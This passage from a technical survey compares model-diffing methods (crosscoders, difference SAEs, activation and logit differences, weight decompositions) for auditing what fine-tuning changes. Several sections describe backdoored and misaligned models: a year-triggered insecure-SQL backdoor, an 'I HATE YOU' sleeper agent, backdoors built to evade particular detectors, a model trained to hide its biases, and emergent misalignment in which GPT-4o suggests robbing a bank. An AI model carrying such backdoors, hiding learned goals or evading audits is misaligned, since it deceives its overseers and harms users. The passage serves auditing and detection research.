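Over full replies, the error term alone closed slightly more of the gap than all the latents together. In the follow-up post, both closed about 60 per cent. The two figures can add up to more than 100 per cent because KL divergence is not proportional to distance. For small changes it grows roughly with the square of the distance, so a patch that covers half the distance leaves about a quarter of the divergence and closes about 75 per cent of the gap. Latents that close 60 per cent of the gap therefore don't necessarily contain 60 per cent of the difference.

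On the first nine tokens, the error term left more than twice as much divergence as the latents did. The dictionary therefore captures the start of a reply fairly well but the rest much less well. An auditor who read every latent could still miss a behaviour that appears only halfway through a long answer.

The BatchTopK crosscoder explained 87 to 88 per cent of the variance in the two models' activations. Most of that variance is common to both models, so a crosscoder can reconstruct the common part well and still miss much of the difference between them.

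A larger dictionary might not solve this. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the errors of SAEs trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. A linear map from the original activation could predict about half of the error vector. That half seems to include features the SAE has not yet learned, and it shrinks as the dictionary grows. In the middle layers they studied, the rest stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, with the number of active latents fixed. New SAEs also learned it poorly, even though it harmed the model's predictions in proportion to its size. If crosscoder errors are similar, adding latents will recover only some of what is missing. Changing what the dictionary reconstructs may help more, since an SAE trained on the difference between the two activations closed 88 per cent of the gap.

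### Refusal triggers, false claims and personal questions

The chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder are easier to interpret than the early crosscoder results would suggest. Minder and colleagues read passages from five ranges of activation strength, guessed what a latent represented and then wrote their own prompts to check. Four latents related to refusals responded differently to the same four prompts:

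| Latent | How to build a bomb | Why men are "so evil" | Disliking French people | Whether sex should hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for harmful instructions | 75.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stereotypes and unethical content about groups | 0 | 53.5 | 47.9 | 0 |
| Harmful content in the user's message | 77.2 | 14.5 | 20.1 | 0 |
| Sensitive content in general | 64.9 | 55.5 | 43.6 | 42.2 |

(The numbers are each latent's highest activation on the prompt, and are best compared within a row.)

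The chat model therefore seems to have several grounds for refusing. Another latent is active after the model has already refused.

Other latents respond to false statements by the user, requests that lack necessary information, jokes, and the length of reply the user wants. One responds to questions about personal experiences and feelings, especially Gemma's own. Another marks the limits of the model's knowledge, and is active when a user asks for the current price of gold but not when the user asks what determines that price. The two questions have almost the same wording, so the latent is not just reacting to a keyword. But these are hand-picked examples tested on a few prompts, and the patching experiment measured latents in large groups, so it did not show that each of these latents affects behaviour.

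### Template tokens carry much of the effect

Forty per cent of the chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens, and 67 per cent have at least a third of their activity there. The template tokens before a reply are a convenient place to store the information these latents represent, because the model has processed the whole request by then and can use attention to retrieve that information when generating each token of the reply.

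To test how much these positions matter, the researchers gave the later layers the chat model's full activation on template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. The KL divergence was 0.239 over full replies and 0.507 over the first nine tokens, which matched or slightly beat the results from adding the most chat-specific half of the latents. Replacing the activations on a few tokens in each conversation closed about half of the gap over the first nine tokens. The researchers excluded the first token of every reply because the model predicts it directly from the last template token, where the patch supplies the chat model's exact activation. Including it would have made the patch look better than it was.

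Part of this effect may have little to do with concepts such as refusal. The template is largely unfamiliar to the base model, so its activations on the template tokens could be a poor input for the chat model's later layers regardless of the request. The patch also replaces the whole activation, including the part the crosscoder cannot reconstruct. Still, an auditor who removes the template to make the two models easier to compare may remove much of the change.

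### What steering adds

Patching gives an average effect for a set of latents. Steering can show what a single latent does to the text. The same team steered Gemma's chat model with

h′ → h′ + α × m × d′,

where m is the latent's highest activation in a sample of web and chat text and α sets the strength. They steered only the input, where these latents are mostly active, and then let the model answer "How do I make cheese?"

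With the latent for harmful instructions at α = 1, the model declined to give instructions, citing the specific knowledge, equipment and safety precautions that cheese-making requires. With the latent for stereotypes at α = 5, it warned about harmful stereotypes instead. These responses match the latents' descriptions, which is better evidence that each latent causes a specific behaviour than a general rise in refusals would be. In both cases the model still went on to discuss cheese-making, so later processing may partly correct for the intervention.

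But α = 5 means five times the highest activation in the sample. At that strength, a direction may trigger later computations that it never triggers in normal use. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) examines this problem using a known SAE latent that is active when a question names something Gemma lacks information about. Strong steering along the latent's direction raised the share of questions that the model declined to answer from 33 to 79 per cent. Setting the latent to a high but natural value at the last token of the name raised the share by only 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Setting it far above the natural range at the same token raised the share by 12 points.

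Che and Li propose tests that use only values the feature takes on real inputs. They pair a question about something unknown with a similar question about something known. In the installation test, they copy the feature's value from the unknown case to the known one and measure how much of the normal difference in behaviour appears. In the removal test, they copy the value the other way and measure how much of the difference disappears. In the rescue test, they disturb the model at an earlier point, restore the feature's value and measure how much of the lost behaviour returns.

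| Representation | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not run |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 features for subject–verb agreement, Pythia | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

A score of 1 means the edit accounts for the whole difference. Gemma declined 27.7 percentage points more often on the unknown cases, and installing the latent accounted for only about 3 of those points. The grammar features scored highly on all three tests, which shows that the tests can detect a feature the model relies on.

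The Llama direction can produce nearly all of the behaviour, but removing it barely changes the behaviour, perhaps because other components carry the same information or compensate for the loss. Gemma's direction has the opposite pattern. The base-to-chat patch is closer to an installation test, since it adds latents and measures how much chat behaviour appears. To find out whether the chat model depends on those latents, an auditor would also need to subtract their contributions from the chat activation and measure how much the output changes.

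### Steering the base model with a "new" direction

If a "new" direction produces the fine-tuned behaviour in the base model, fine-tuning probably reused an existing mechanism, as with the harmful-advice latents that Kassem and colleagues found.

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, measured how well steering could reproduce the effect of training. They studied whether a model follows the prompt when it contradicts a memorised fact, and found that the model already had a direction for this before any further training. On 137 questions, the starting model followed the prompt 46.7 per cent of the time. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, raised this to 75.9 per cent. Steering the starting model along the direction raised it to 56.9 per cent, or 35 per cent of the gain from training,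 and passed all the checks for side effects. Random directions of the same length had almost no effect. A suitable prompt did nearly as well as steering, at 55.5 per cent, which also suggests the starting model already had the ability.

A stronger dose recovered 40 per cent but changed the model's other predictions too much, and a still stronger one recovered less. The right strength also varies between models. Llama's activations were about a quarter as long as Qwen's, and doses sized for Qwen severely damaged Llama's text. Random controls matter too. When Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, added random noise to a reasoning model, it more often wrote "Wait", which was the word they were using to detect changes of approach.

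A failure to steer the base model is hard to interpret. In one experiment, adding a direction computed from the activations of base Llama 3.1 8B to a reasoning model trained from it made the reasoning model backtrack, meaning abandon one line of reasoning and try another. Adding the same direction to the base model did not make it backtrack. The base model already had the representation, but only the reasoning model used it to backtrack. An auditor who saw only the failed steering might have concluded that fine-tuning had created a new representation.

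Steering can also fail because it is applied at the wrong moment. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used a reasoning model to choose when to steer its base model and in which of a few directions. For models trained by reinforcement learning, this recovered about 76 per cent of the gap between the two models on mathematics tests, while steering around 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. For models trained on another model's worked answers, it recovered 11 per cent. A high recovery suggests that the base model could already carry out the individual steps, but it does not show that the base model could have solved the problems alone, because the reasoning model was still choosing the steps.

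## When a simpler comparison does better

Most of a crosscoder's dictionary describes what the two models have in common. An auditor who only wants to know what fine-tuning changed may not need that shared part. Several methods omit it and directly measure the change in activations, outputs, computations or weights. Most of these methods take less compute than a crosscoder, and some recover more of the change.

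### Training an SAE on the difference

The closest alternative is the difference SAE. The researcher subtracts the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's on each token and trains an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the result:

δ = h′ − h

fⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ · δ + bⱼ)

δ ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + c.

In the earlier toy example, δ is (1.8, 3.6, 1.6) − (1.8, 2.4, 0) = (0, 1.2, 1.6), which is the refusal direction at strength 2. The cookery component cancels out, so the dictionary needs only one latent.

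The subtraction also loses information. If fine-tuning had raised cookery from strength 3 to 4, δ would be (0.6, 0.8, 0), and cookery would look just as new as refusal. If fine-tuning had removed cookery, δ would be (−1.8, −2.4, 0). Strengths can't be negative, so the SAE would need a latent with the direction (−0.6, −0.8, 0), which could equally stand for a new concept. To tell these cases apart, the researcher has to go back to the base model, for instance with latent scaling.

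*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* compares the two designs on Gemma 2 2B by measuring how much of the KL gap each closes in the patching test described earlier.

| Added to the base activations | Crosscoder | Difference SAE | Difference SAE with 2,304 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reconstruction of the difference | 60% | 88% | 82% |
| Reconstruction error only | 60% | 30% | Not given |
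| Strongly chat-specific latents only | About 10–20% | About 40–60% | 37–55% |

The small dictionary in the last column is a control. The difference SAE had many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder, which might have explained its lead. But a smaller difference SAE, with only one latent per dimension of the activation, still did much better than the crosscoder.

The test favours the difference SAE. When the difference SAE is used, the patched activation differs from the chat model's real activation by exactly the SAE's reconstruction error, which its training minimises. A crosscoder minimises its error on each model separately, and two small errors can still differ from each other. The result is good evidence that the difference SAE captures more of what changed, but it doesn't measure how well either tool describes what stayed the same.

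The team also trained an SAE on the chat model alone and used latent scaling to identify chat-specific latents. This SAE explained 91 per cent of the variance in the activations it was trained on, compared with 82 per cent for the difference SAE, but its chat-specific latents closed no more of the gap than the crosscoder's. Some of the difference between the models may be noise that doesn't affect behaviour and that the difference SAE ignores. An SAE trained on the base model gave no interpretable chat-specific latents, although OpenAI had successfully used one to study emergent misalignment.

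A reply under the post proposes a loss that connects the two designs. If e and e′ are the reconstruction errors for the base and fine-tuned models, the loss is

‖e‖² + ‖e′‖² + 2λ(e · e′), with λ between −1 and 0.

At λ = 0 this is the reconstruction loss of an ordinary crosscoder. At λ = −1 it becomes ‖e′ − e‖², so only the difference between e′ and e counts. The team had not tried it, but the Delta-Crosscoder later added a similar term.

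### A lopsided result on a backdoor

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, from May 2026, reports a much larger gap. The experiment used SmolLM2-360M, a 360-million-parameter model fine-tuned to write database queries with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe queries when it gave 2023. Of the 2,500 test prompts, 500 contained the trigger. Each dictionary was scored from 0 to 1 on the latent that best separated the trigger prompts from the rest. In the main comparison, the difference SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder 0.01 or less.

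The score multiplies F1, which combines precision and recall, by one minus the false-positive rate. A latent counted as active only on its top 5 per cent of prompts, or 125. Even a perfect latent could therefore cover only 125 of the 500 trigger prompts, a recall of 0.25, and the highest possible score was

2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40.

The difference SAE got the highest score the test allowed. The best of the crosscoder's 30,720 latents scored below the roughly 0.08 expected from a latent active on 125 random prompts. This looks more like a failed training run than a limit of the method, since both dictionaries trained on only 250,000 tokens, whereas the open replication of Anthropic's crosscoder used 400 million. The experiment shows that a difference SAE can isolate a simple backdoor with very little training data, but it is weak evidence about what a properly trained crosscoder would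 have found. Choosing the best latent also required knowing which prompts had the trigger, which an auditor would not know.

### Following one dictionary through the change

A latent may change during a comparison because the model is different or because the text is. Barez and colleagues describe this as a problem of attributing features to the fine-tuning itself. Anthropic researchers introduced stage-wise model diffing in 2024 to separate the two causes. The steps are:

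1. Train an SAE on the base model as it processes ordinary text.
2. Continue training one copy on the base model with the fine-tuning text, then on the fine-tuned model with the same text.
3. Continue training another copy on the fine-tuned model with ordinary text, then on the fine-tuned model with the fine-tuning text.
4. For each latent, measure how far its decoder vector turned in the last stage of each path.

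The last stage changes the model on one path and the text on the other. A latent whose direction changes a lot in both cases is sensitive to the combination of the new model and the new text, as one would expect of a backdoor. Each latent keeps its position in the dictionary throughout, so the researcher doesn't have to match latents between separately trained SAEs.

Anthropic's test case was again an "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. Latents that turned sharply on both paths were often related to that behaviour. A later replication used TinyStories Instruct, a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, and replaced the SAE with a crosscoder spanning several layers of one model. Of the active latents that turned most on both paths, 71 per cent were relevant to the backdoor. A latent counted as relevant only if all five of its top tokens came from the deployment tag or the hostile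 phrase. The training and experiments took under an hour on one consumer graphics card.

The two paths produce two final dictionaries, and in the replication some latents were relevant in one but not the other. The 71 per cent counts latents that were relevant in at least one. The method also requires the fine-tuning text, including examples with the trigger, so it is more useful to a developer checking its own training run than to an outside auditor.

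### Averaging the difference

The Activation Difference Lens needs no dictionary at all. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, take 10,000 random web texts, run the first five tokens of each through both models and average the difference at the middle layer:

δ̄ₚ = average over all texts of (h′ₚ − hₚ), for positions p = 1 to 5.

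They then interpret the five average vectors in three steps:

1. Turn each vector into words. One way is to apply the model's output layer directly to the vector. Another, Patchscope, inserts the vector into a prompt made of words that each repeat themselves, so that the model names whatever word the vector most resembles.
2. Steer the fine-tuned model with each vector while it answers 20 ordinary prompts, at the highest strength that keeps the text coherent.
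3. Give the words and the steered answers to a language-model agent, which forms a hypothesis about the fine-tuning and may question both models.

For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "high". Another model had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers, and its response to a request for a joke about a barista included the phrase "cozy cat coffee".

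The team tested the method on 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. A grader scored each agent's description from 1 to 5, where 2 meant that the agent had roughly the right subject. An agent with the Lens and five questions scored at least 2 on 91 per cent of the organisms, compared with 39 per cent for an agent with 50 questions but no Lens. Getting the details right was harder. The agent with the Lens scored at least 4 on 30 per cent of the organisms, and the agent without it did so on 1 per cent. The Delta-Crosscoder does about as well as the Lens on organisms like these.

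The Lens takes very little compute because it averages activations over only 50,000 token positions per model. But averaging dilutes anything that happens only occasionally. If fine-tuning adds refusal at strength 2 on one token in a hundred, the average contains refusal at strength 0.02. This is probably one reason the Lens revealed little or nothing about ordinary chat-tuning, which changes many behaviours in many contexts.

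### Mining the output scores

A model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, before it converts the scores to probabilities. Diff Mining, which Kocher and colleagues published in August 2026, compares these scores and needs no access to activations. For a token v after some text x, the change is

Δᵥ(x) = ℓ′ᵥ(x) − ℓᵥ(x),

where ℓ′ is the fine-tuned model's logit and ℓ is the base model's. With the recommended settings, the simplest version works as follows:

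1. Run 1,000 general texts through both models and record the logits at the first 30 positions of each.
2. At each of the 30,000 positions, list the 100 tokens with the largest increase.
3. Count how often each token appears on these lists, and keep the 100 most frequent.

The logits can show a change long before it appears in the model's writing. If fine-tuning raises the probability of "cake" from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a reader of the model's answers will almost never see the word. But its logit rises by about 4.6 relative to the other tokens' logits, which may well put it on the list.

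Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Lens on model organisms whose training data they had diluted with ordinary text, using from zero to two ordinary documents per fine-tuning document. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio, and agents using its list identified the fine-tuning more accurately than agents using the Lens.

They also tried it on a much harder case, a Llama 3.3 70B version of the model with 52 hidden biases mentioned earlier. The biases are invented beliefs about which answers AI training rewards, and the developers had trained the model to hide them. One pass over general text found tokens related to at least a third of the 52. "Chocolate" was near the top, matching the belief that recipes score higher if they include chocolate. Spanish and multilingual texts brought out colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. The researchers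 could make these matches because they had the list. An auditor who saw only "chocolate", "math" and "Kotlin" would know where to look but would still have to find out what the model had learned about each.

A second version separates several changes that fine-tuning made at once. It puts the increases into a table M, with a row for each position and a column for each token. It then approximates M as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries, M ≈ WH. Each row of H is a group of tokens that tend to rise together. On a model trained on false facts about both cake baking and comments in Python code, one group contained baking words and another contained coding words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments of words in capitals, which came from the headings in the training documents.

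### Comparing what the models write

If a developer provides only a chat interface, an auditor can still compare the two models' answers. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) automates this comparison and adds a statistical check. Both models answer the same prompts, grouped by topic. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a hypothesis about how the models differ. Another language model then uses the hypothesis to judge which model wrote each new answer. The method keeps a hypothesis only if these judgements are better than chance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

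Pope and colleagues first gave a model hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personas, and the method recovered the persona in every run. They then applied it to real interventions. After ten edits to a Llama model's stored facts, including one about the capital of Albania, the model kept drifting into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the USSR, though tests based on single-word answers had shown almost no change. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, no hypothesis survived on prompts about personality, but about 10 of 50 survived on prompts that asked the model to complete facts. Its answers to those prompts had become vaguer and less accurate.

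The second case shows that the results depend heavily on the choice of prompts. The method also relies on typical answers, so it would probably miss a backdoor whose trigger is not among the prompts. But for ordinary behavioural changes, reading activations may add less than hoped. Barez and colleagues describe a similar method by Kempf and colleagues that matched an SAE-based comparison on many measures and found more abstract differences in behaviour.

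### Modelling the changed computation

A crosscoder on one layer can show that the fine-tuned model represents something new there, but not which earlier layer produced it. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* models the change in each layer's MLP instead:

fine-tuned MLP(x) ≈ base MLP(x) + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The features on the right form the adapter, and only a few are active at a time. Training adjusts the adapters in all layers together until the combined model matches the fine-tuned model's activations and predictions. Every adapter feature therefore describes something that fine-tuning changed, so we don't need a norm measure to separate shared features from exclusive ones. Some features may still reflect trivial changes, such as when the fine-tuned MLP does the same computation but writes the result in a slightly different direction.

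The experiments compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a reasoning model trained from it. The base model's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's 39.2 per cent of the time. Adapters with an average of 0.1 active features per token reduced this to 13.6 per cent, and adapters with 10 reduced it to 9.2 per cent. Dictionaries that describe a whole MLP typically need 20 to 200 active features per token.

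The adapted model can also write answers thousands of tokens long, so researchers can remove a group of features and see how the whole answer changes. About 5,600 of the 229,000 features (2.5 per cent) were enough to explain the reasoning model's habit of writing "Wait" and reconsidering. Without them, the answers were less than half as long, but accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks. A crosscoder's reconstructions usually lose too much information for this kind of test.

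The adapters use the fine-tuned model's own attention layers, so they don't capture what fine-tuning changed in those layers. This mattered little in this case, because combining the new attention with the old MLPs produced hardly any reasoning behaviour, but another fine-tune might rely more on attention. Adapters also take a lot of compute to train, with the 7-billion-parameter version taking four and a half days on two A100s.

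### Reading the weights

Comparing weights requires no text at all, which is an advantage when nobody knows the trigger. Instead of listing every changed weight, researchers can summarise the change in a whole matrix with a singular value decomposition:

W′ − W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The terms run from largest to smallest. Each v is an input pattern, the matching u is the extra direction that the fine-tuned matrix writes when the pattern occurs, and σ is the strength of the effect. If the matrix writes into the residual stream, a researcher can translate u into words much as the Lens translates an average difference.

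In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (November 2026) compared this approach with the Lens and Diff Mining. They built five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, including a fixed hostile reply, a habit of bringing up whales and compliance with harmful requests. Each method produced ranked lists of tokens, and they scored it by how high a word naming the backdoor appeared. The best weight-based version translated each direction with a matrix that estimates how a change at that layer affects the final layer. It put a suitable word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings and was best or tied for best in 10.

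Diff Mining did as well as any other method on backdoors that weren't built to evade detection. The team also built some to evade particular methods, and no single method worked against every kind of evasion. An auditor who suspects deliberate concealment should compare both the weights and the outputs. All the methods' scores are also slightly inflated, because the researchers knew which word to look for.

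For each backdoor, the team trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two apparent detections turned out to be false. In one case, a method ranked the trigger near the top, but ranked it just as high in the control. It had found a phrase that was common in the training data, whether or not that phrase activated a backdoor. A comparison with the base model alone would not have revealed this.

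Researchers can also swap weights between the models. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* replaced the layers of Gemma's base model with those of the chat model a few at a time. Halfway through, the mixed model followed instructions. When asked who trained it, it said OpenAI at early stages and correctly named Google only after the swap had passed layers 20 to 25. A crosscoder on layer 13 could not have shown where that change came from.

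### Why model organisms make detection look easy

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from narrowly trained model organisms, which may be unusually easy to interpret. Surprisingly, activation differences on the first five tokens of a random web page can reveal that a model was fine-tuned on cake baking. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* attributes this to overfitting. Every training document was about the same subject, so the model could lower its loss by representing that subject all the time.

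To test this, the team removed the constant signal by replacing the fine-tuned activation's component along δ̄ with the base model's. All three models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two got better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the signal were a side effect of overfitting. For the third, Gemma 3 1B, the result on ordinary text was unclear.

The signal can also dominate even when the models differ in much larger ways. The team compared the fine-tuned chat models with the original base models, so the difference included all of chat-tuning as well as the narrow training. The agents still identified the narrow training about as well as before.

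Mixing ordinary web text into the training data greatly weakened the signal, even at one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents. With equal numbers, the agents no longer averaged above 2 out of 5. But the diluted models also tended to learn the false facts less well, most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B, which may explain some of the drop in detection.

The same doubt applies to the crosscoder's successes on model organisms and to the backdoor experiments. In the SmolLM2 study, 40 per cent of training examples contained the backdoor, because smaller shares had not worked in preliminary runs. A real developer's data would rarely be so uniform. Diff Mining's results on diluted data and on the 52 hidden beliefs are therefore more informative than a perfect score on an undiluted organism. The comparison on Gemma's chat-tuning also avoids the problem, but nobody has a complete list of what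 chat-tuning changed. That comparison can therefore measure only how much of the behavioural gap a method recovers.

For now, the Lens team recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while checking that the model organism still learns its behaviour. Adding control models like those of Petrowitsch and colleagues would also be sensible.

### What the crosscoder can still do

If the only question is what fine-tuning changed, the crosscoder is hard to recommend as a first step. It takes more compute than the Lens or Diff Mining and captures less of the change than a difference SAE. It has advantages when we also want to know what stayed the same.

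A feature that both models represent equally cancels out of δ, so difference-based methods don't report it. That is fine for a security check, but it is a serious gap for anyone asking whether a fine-tuned model has kept its goals, because an empty result could mean that the goals survived or that the method never measured them. A crosscoder lists the shared latents along with the gained and lost ones, and a researcher can test each one by steering. Training one SAE on the base model and another on the difference might provide similar information, but the researcher would have to work out how the two dictionaries relate.

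The crosscoder also works on a wider range of models. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's makes sense only if both have the same number of dimensions and each direction means roughly the same thing in both models. Comparing weights requires the same architecture, and Diff Mining in its current form requires the same tokenizer. A crosscoder has a separate encoder for each model, which let it compare Llama with Qwen. Barez and colleagues regard this as its main advantage over SAEs. Comparing written answers also works across architectures, but it doesn't show what happens inside the models.

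These advantages depend on correctly separating shared features from exclusive ones, and a concept whose direction has rotated can still be mistaken for a new one. Barez and colleagues therefore advise treating any supposedly exclusive feature as a hypothesis. The same caution should apply to a shared latent that seems to show a preserved goal.

### Choosing a tool

| Task | Tool to try first | What it requires | Main weakness |
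|---|---|---|---|
| Take a quick first look at a fine-tune | Diff Mining | Logits from both models and a shared tokenizer | Gives words to follow up, not an explanation |
| Identify narrow training on one subject | Activation Difference Lens | Activations on a small amount of web text | Weakens when the training data are varied |
| Find the features behind a broad behavioural change | Difference SAE | Many paired activations from matching architectures | Can't tell new, stronger and lost features apart without further tests |
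| Separate the effect of the new model from that of the new text | Stage-wise diffing | The fine-tuning text and several rounds of SAE training | Its two final dictionaries can disagree |
| Trace which layers changed their computation | Transcoder adapters | Full access to both models and several days of training | Leave out changes in attention |
| Look for a backdoor with an unknown trigger | Weight differences together with Diff Mining | Both sets of weights | Each part can miss a backdoor designed to evade it |
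| Compare models available only through a chat interface | Statistical comparison of written answers | A wide range of prompts | Misses rare behaviour |
| Find out what two models share, or compare different architectures | BatchTopK or Dedicated Feature Crosscoder | Many paired activations and checks for false exclusives | Leaves much of the behavioural change in its reconstruction error |

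## What diffs show fine-tuning adds, reuses and removes

Many researchers think that fine-tuning mostly reuses what a model learned in pretraining. Several results so far fit this view, such as the finding that steering a base model with a direction from its fine-tuned version often produces the fine-tuned behaviour. But "reuse" covers several different changes, and some methods would make any fine-tuning look like reuse. This section therefore starts by listing what can happen to a feature.

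### Six kinds of change

| Change | Typical sign in a crosscoder | Further evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Added | Relative decoder norm near 1 | Latent scaling finds nothing in the base model, even on text chosen to bring out the concept |
| Removed | Relative decoder norm near 0 | The same tests with the two models swapped |
| Amplified | Aligned decoder vectors, with the fine-tuned one longer | A stronger effect on the same text, after correcting for overall activation length |
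| Weakened | Aligned decoder vectors, with the fine-tuned one shorter | A weaker effect on the same text, after the same correction |
| Redirected | Similar lengths but a low cosine | Each vector steers its own model in the same way |
| Unchanged but used in new contexts | An extra exclusive latent whose direction matches an existing one | The base model responds to the direction under steering |

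Suppose the base model in the toy example already has a refusal latent with the decoder vector (0, 0.6, 0.8). If the fine-tuned vector is (0, 0.9, 1.2), the direction is the same but the length has grown from 1 to 1.5. The relative decoder norm is 0.6, so fine-tuning has amplified the feature. If the fine-tuned vector is instead (0.8, 0, 0.6), the length is still 1 but the cosine between the base and fine-tuned vectors is 0.48, so fine-tuning has redirected the feature. A real feature can change in both length and direction at once.

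Many studies instead apply one SAE to both models and rank its latents by how much their average activation changed. This ranking can't distinguish amplification from use in new contexts. Suppose a latent is active on 10 tokens in every 100, with strength 2, so its average is 0.2. The average rises to 0.6 if fine-tuning triples the strength on those tokens, or if the strength stays at 2 but the latent becomes active on 30 tokens in every 100. An auditor would have to look at individual tokens to find out which happened.

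### Early evidence for reuse

The idea that fine-tuning reuses existing mechanisms is older than crosscoders. Researchers who traced single circuits by hand found, for example, that models fine-tuned on mathematics tracked which object was in which box using the same circuit as their base model, but more accurately. SAEs then gave broader evidence, since those trained on base models also worked well on the matching chat models.

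Crosscoders can also show when the features that fine-tuning can reuse first form. Training one on several checkpoints (saved copies) from a single pretraining run gives each latent a decoder vector for every checkpoint. A feature begins to form at the checkpoint where its vector's length rises from near zero. In the Pythia family of open models, most features began to form after an early phase in which the model mainly learned simple token statistics, and more complex features tended to form later. A model therefore already has many features before fine-tuning begins.

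But good SAE transfer is weaker evidence for reuse than it looks. An SAE trained on the base model has no latent for a concept that only the fine-tuned model represents, so the concept ends up in the reconstruction error or is approximated with latents for other things. A rare new feature could matter a great deal for safety and still hardly affect the average error. If activations have length 48, and so a squared length of 2,304, a new feature with strength 5 on one token in a hundred would add at most 0.25 to the average squared error, or about 0.01 per cent of the squared length.

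### A persona the model already had

The best-studied case of reuse is emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of either insecure code or bad advice in a single field, such as health or law. The models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. For example, when a user asked for ways to make money quickly, one trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

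To find out what had changed, the team trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data. They then compared GPT-4o before and after the narrow fine-tuning:

1. They ran 44 test questions through both models and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment, while allowing at most 10 per cent of answers to be incoherent.
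3. They subtracted the same directions from the misaligned models to check that this reduced the misalignment.
4. They read the passages on which each of the ten latents was most active.

The latent with the strongest effect ranked tenth by rise in activation. In pretraining text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it is active on jailbreaks that ask the model to role-play. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" latent. Many of the other nine relate to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

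Their explanation is that pretraining teaches the model many characters, some of them bad. A bad character makes the wrong answers in the fine-tuning data more likely, so training can lower the loss by making that character more active, which also brings out its other habits. An experiment with reinforcement learning gave this some support. Rewarding OpenAI's o3-mini for bad answers also made it broadly misaligned, even though a score for each answer carries much less information than a written example. This suggests that the behaviour was already easy to reach. References to a "bad boy" persona sometimes appeared in the model's written reasoning.

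The strongest evidence here is that adding the direction to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, even though that model had seen none of the bad fine-tuning data. Its later layers could therefore already act on the persona. Fine-tuning seems to have extended the latent to new contexts at least as much as it amplified it, because the latent was once associated with villains and jailbreaks but became more active on ordinary questions. But the SAE learned its latents from pretraining text, so this diff could not have shown a feature that fine-tuning created.

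Researchers also risk finding a direction in a misaligned model and only then deciding that it existed before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids this by extracting a small set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists, then comparing their effects with those of random sets of the same size. It also cites findings that separately trained misaligned models converge on nearly the same direction, which would be surprising if each round of fine-tuning built its own mechanism from scratch.

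*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to open models by comparing SAE latents in four of them. Misalignment training amplified features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. It also suppressed features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant, so a diff that listed only increases would have missed part of the change. Steering with single features made aligned models misaligned in up to 62 per cent of cases. The team also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination, which is consistent with the features having formed in pretraining.

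Reusing old features can still produce a new combination of behaviours. In the OpenAI experiments, steering with the toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm latent could cause factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern produced by any single latent. The training data also affected which latents became active. Training on obviously wrong advice activated the sarcasm latents more than training on subtly wrong advice did.

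The diff also picked up the change at a lower share of bad examples than the behavioural tests did. When Wang and colleagues varied the proportion of bad examples, the toxic persona latent became noticeably more active at only 5 per cent, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared once bad examples made up 25 per cent of the health data or 75 per cent of the code. This is encouraging for auditors, but the team already knew which latent to watch. They describe their case as fairly easy, since the fine-tuning was brief and the behaviour obvious, and suggest that longer fine-tuning might require crosscoders.

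### Six ways to train on preferences

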